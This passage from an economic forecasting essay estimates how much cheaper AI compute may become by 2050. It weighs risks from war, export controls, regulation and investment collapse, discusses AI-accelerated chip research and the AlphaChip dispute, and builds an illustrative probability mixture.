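A few firms and factories make all the most advanced chips, so a single war or government could interrupt most of the supply. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the industry's weak points, cites a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers for the old 130 nm process but only five for the 20–22 nm processes. It argues that a state could stop production by attacking or regulating these factories, though a small terrorist group could not.

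The essay also points out that the record of Moore's law includes no such shock. It covers only decades with generous government support and no major war in the United States, Japan or Taiwan. Forecast ranges based on that record therefore leave out this risk.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30% chance that war delays transformative AI beyond 2043. They assume that AI has already become very capable, which they think makes war more likely because other countries would fear losing power and export markets. They expect that if China invaded Taiwan, sanctions alone would shut down most AI chip production.

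The effect on prices in 2050 depends mostly on when the war happens. Suppose it stops progress for five years, about as long as it takes to build new factories. If the cost would otherwise have halved every 2.5 years, an early war makes compute in 2050 four times as expensive as it would have been. That is a serious setback, but the cost would still fall a long way by 2050. A war in the late 2040s could be much worse for buyers, because they would be competing for chips that nobody could replace.

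A 30% risk of disruption over 20 years is about 1.8% a year. If a disruption lasts five years, the chance that 2050 falls within one is about 9%. This is probably too high for a world without very capable AI, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose the 30% for a world that has it.

Export controls mainly make compute more expensive for the countries they target. The H20, for example, gave Chinese buyers far less performance per dollar than the H100. Controls could also slow progress everywhere if they split the industry into two supply chains that each repeat the other's research. But rivalry between two blocs might attract more public money for chips.

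The effect of government limits on AI would depend on what they restricted. A cap on the size of training runs would reduce demand for chips, so they might get cheaper at first, but chipmakers would then have less money for research and new factories. A cap on chip production would raise prices immediately, no matter how little chips cost to make.

*Slowing Moore's Law* argues that if production moved to smaller, unregulated factories, the move itself would raise prices, because advanced chips are affordable only when huge factories make them in large numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30% chance that regulation delays transformative AI beyond 2043, again assuming that AI is already very capable. They don't say how much of that delay would come from limits on hardware.

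### An investment collapse

If investment fell, compute would probably get cheaper for a few years, because owners would rent out idle chips at low prices. It would then probably get more expensive, because chipmakers would have cancelled new factories.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 5% chance that a depression delays transformative AI beyond 2043. They assume that a severe depression happens once every 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance in 20 years, and that it would have a 50% chance of causing such a delay. But a collapse limited to AI and chips is much more likely than a general depression, since the chip industry has had repeated slumps. Hadshar reports that some superforecasters also worried about a global economic decline or too little demand for more efficient chips.

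A cancelled factory is often only delayed. Intel began building Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011 and stopped in January 2014, after about $1 billion of construction. It later resumed work, and the factory opened in 2020.

Rising factory costs may also be less of an obstacle than they appear. According to a 2003 article quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, a factory cost about $2 billion at the time, instead of the $10 billion that Rock's law implied. The cost was the same as in the late 1990s, even though factories had become more productive.

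A long collapse would do more harm by stopping the growth of research. Economists summarise the returns to research with a number called r:

**r = growth rate of the technology ÷ growth rate of research effort**

This holds while both grow steadily. Under the simplest version of the formula that *GATE* uses for hardware research, r is also the number of times the technology doubles each time total research to date doubles. Bloom and colleagues' figures give an r of about 4.5 for chip density, and Nintil's narrower figures give about 3.

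If r is 4.5, halving the cost of compute every 2.5 years requires research effort to grow by about 6% a year. All past research then adds up to about 16 years of research at today's level. If effort stopped growing, another 25 years of research would multiply that total by 2.54. Compute would become about 66 times cheaper (2.54^4.5), instead of the 1,000 times cheaper it would become if effort kept growing. If r is 3, it would become only about 35 times cheaper.

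So even if research didn't grow for 25 years, progress would slow rather than stall. It would stall only if research shrank or chips reached a physical limit that more research couldn't overcome.

### Could AI speed up chip research?

AI could make compute cheaper much faster than these trends suggest if it could do the research itself. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the most explicit argument for this. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI designs better chips, which run more and better automated researchers that design even better chips.

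This loop speeds up or slows down depending on r. Suppose r is 3 and AI doubles the total amount of chip research ever done. Chips then become 8 (2³) times better and can run 8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, so it takes less time. If r is below 1, the number of AI researchers less than doubles while the research needed doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

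Davidson and colleagues estimate r in several steps:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Recent record for FLOP per dollar, counting all research inputs | 5 |
| Counting only thinking, which they take to be 60% of those inputs | 3 |
| Better hardware also makes each AI researcher more capable | 6 |
| Progress gets harder as the easier improvements run out | 4 |

They expect r to be somewhat lower still, but comfortably above 1, because several experts think current chip technology is near its limits. They put the chance that this loop alone would make AI progress accelerate at about 65%. That estimate applies only after AI has fully automated the research, and it ignores human obstacles such as regulation. They describe the work as a rough research note.

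Their estimate looks too high for the chips of the next 25 years. The known sources of better chips together give a 22- to 68-fold gain by 2050. If research effort keeps growing by 7–11% a year, as it did in the two estimates above, r for all inputs is only about 1.2 to 2.5. Counting only thinking lowers it to between 0.7 and 1.5, and adjusting for more capable AI researchers raises it to between 1.4 and 3. The whole range is above 1 only because of this last adjustment.

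Even a feedback loop that speeds up eventually reaches a limit. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the same researchers estimate that chip technology could improve about a millionfold. But the cost of electricity limits ordinary silicon to about 10²² FLOP per dollar, roughly 3,500 times what a large buyer got in late 2025. Reaching a millionfold gain in FLOP per dollar would therefore require a different kind of hardware or much cheaper power.

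**Steps that AI can't hurry.** The same paper lists several delays between a better idea and cheaper compute. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but making as many chips as already exist takes about a year. Building a new factory takes years. Chip research is also harder to automate than software research, because it covers many kinds of task and researchers often pass on their knowledge in person. An AI can simulate a new transistor quickly, but someone still has to make it and test how many copies fail.

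These delays matter because software could improve much faster. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, simulates software and hardware research alongside growing spending on training. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, his median estimate is that AI will take 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The essay's own forecast is for a slower transition. At Davidson's median pace, a factory begun at the start of the transition would still be under construction when AI became able to automate all cognitive tasks.

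**The dispute over AlphaChip.** The best-known test of AI in chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to place a chip's large blocks of circuitry. Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPUs.

In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and their colleagues at the University of California, San Diego tried to reproduce the results. They found that older optimisation methods and commercial software often did better. Google replied that they had skipped the step in which the system learns from earlier chips and had used far less computing power than Google had. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and did not retract it. The critics' results are good evidence that the method isn't easy to reproduce, but they can't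 establish how well Google's version works on its own chips.

The dispute matters little for the cost of compute. A better layout makes a chip somewhat faster or smaller and saves engineers' time, but design accounts for only about $2,000 of a $35,000 B200. AlphaChip doesn't make transistors smaller, memory cheaper or packages more reliable. To bring back the old rate of progress, AI would have to help with those problems too.

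Something other than the shortage of researchers may also be limiting progress. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains that if each researcher achieves less than before, the obvious remedy is to add a vast number of AI researchers. If Fort and colleagues are right that ideas are still plentiful and the difficulty comes after them, adding researchers would help less. For chips, these later difficulties include expensive experiments and slow factories.

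### What the published probabilities mean

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the most detailed published probabilities. They divide the path to transformative AI by 2043 into ten steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed. By their definition, transformative AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
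| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| The cost of running AI falls below $25 an hour for work equal to one human's | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
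| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The 16% estimate depends more on how much compute AI will need than on hardware costs. It is based on an estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, and on 80% confidence that AI will need between a ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as much. Hardware in 2023 is estimated to have been about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and is expected to improve at most 100-fold, so AI could run for $25 an hour only if it needed no more than about a thousandth of the brain's compute.

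A bell curve on a logarithmic scale with their 80% range gives a 17% chance of this, close to their figure. The chance would be 10% if hardware improved only 10-fold and 26% if it improved 1,000-fold, so a hundredfold difference in hardware progress changes the chance by only 16 percentage points.

The 46% chance of expanding production also depends mainly on how much compute AI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think manufacturing would be easy if AI needed 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. By the earlier estimate, all the AI chips due to ship in 2027 need about 1.2 million wafers. The 46% assumes that running costs have already fallen below $25 an hour, so it isn't the overall chance that chip production will expand.

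The usual objection to this method is that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer, even when each one seems reasonable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit this, but reply that their steps don't assume any particular algorithm and that their probabilities for later steps account for success in earlier ones. For example, they assume that in a world close to transformative AI, industry would build factories and power plants far faster than it does today.

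That reply is convincing for only some of the steps. The 5% risk from a depression is based on a general rate of one every 200 years, which they don't seem to have adjusted for a world with rapidly improving AI. The last five risks in the table combine to a 62% chance that something derails progress, where derailing means delaying transformative AI past 2043. A delay of a few years would count, but it might hardly affect the cost of compute in 2050.

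Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated this risk more directly. The typical superforecaster gave about a 5% chance that a dollar would buy no more than 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2050. That is barely more than a large buyer got in late 2025, so it would mean almost no progress for 25 years. But they made this forecast without knowing how quickly prices would fall by 2025, so 5% now looks too high.

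### An illustrative mixture for 2050

None of these probabilities gives a distribution for the cost of compute, but a simple mixture can show which assumptions matter. It starts from 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for a large buyer in 2025 and combines three paths:

- **Stall:** compute becomes about 10 times cheaper by 2050.
- **Slow path:** it becomes about 100 times cheaper, as the known improvements in chips and manufacturing suggest.
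- **Continued trend:** it becomes about 1,000 times cheaper, as Cotra forecast.

Each path is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale around its central figure, with a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.5. The table shows how the results change with the weights. The fourth column gives the gain that compute has a 90% chance of exceeding.

| Weights (stall / slow / trend) | Median gain | Median FLOP per dollar in 2050 | Gain with 90% probability | Chance of at least 1,000-fold |
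|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 50% / 30% | 120-fold | 4 × 10²⁰ | 10-fold | 15% |
| 10% / 50% / 40% | 200-fold | 6 × 10²⁰ | 21-fold | 20% |
| 20% / 30% / 50% | 280-fold | 8 × 10²⁰ | 10-fold | 25% |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 60-fold | 2 × 10²⁰ | 5-fold | 10% |

The weights in the first row seem reasonable, though they are judgements rather than calculations. The slow path gets the most weight because it needs no unknown technology. Continuing the trend probably requires either new hardware or AI that greatly speeds up chip research. The 20% for a stall covers an early physical limit, a lasting break in supply and a long decline in research.

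Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the slow path to the continued trend, as in the third row, more than doubles the median gain but leaves the low tail unchanged from the first row. Halving the chance of a stall, as in the second row, doubles the gain at the low end. Good news about AI chip research should therefore make a forecaster more optimistic about the typical outcome, but not about the low end unless it also makes a stall less likely.

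These figures are costs, and buyers could pay more. In December 2026 the rent for a B200 was about 3.5 times the cost of owning one. With the first row's weights, a one in five chance of a shortage with a similar markup in 2050 would lower the median gain from about 120-fold to 100-fold, and the gain that has a 90% chance of being reached from 10-fold to 7-fold. But a buyer during such a shortage would pay the full 3.5 times the underlying cost. If that cost halves every 3.8 years, the buyer would be paying what it was about seven years earlier.
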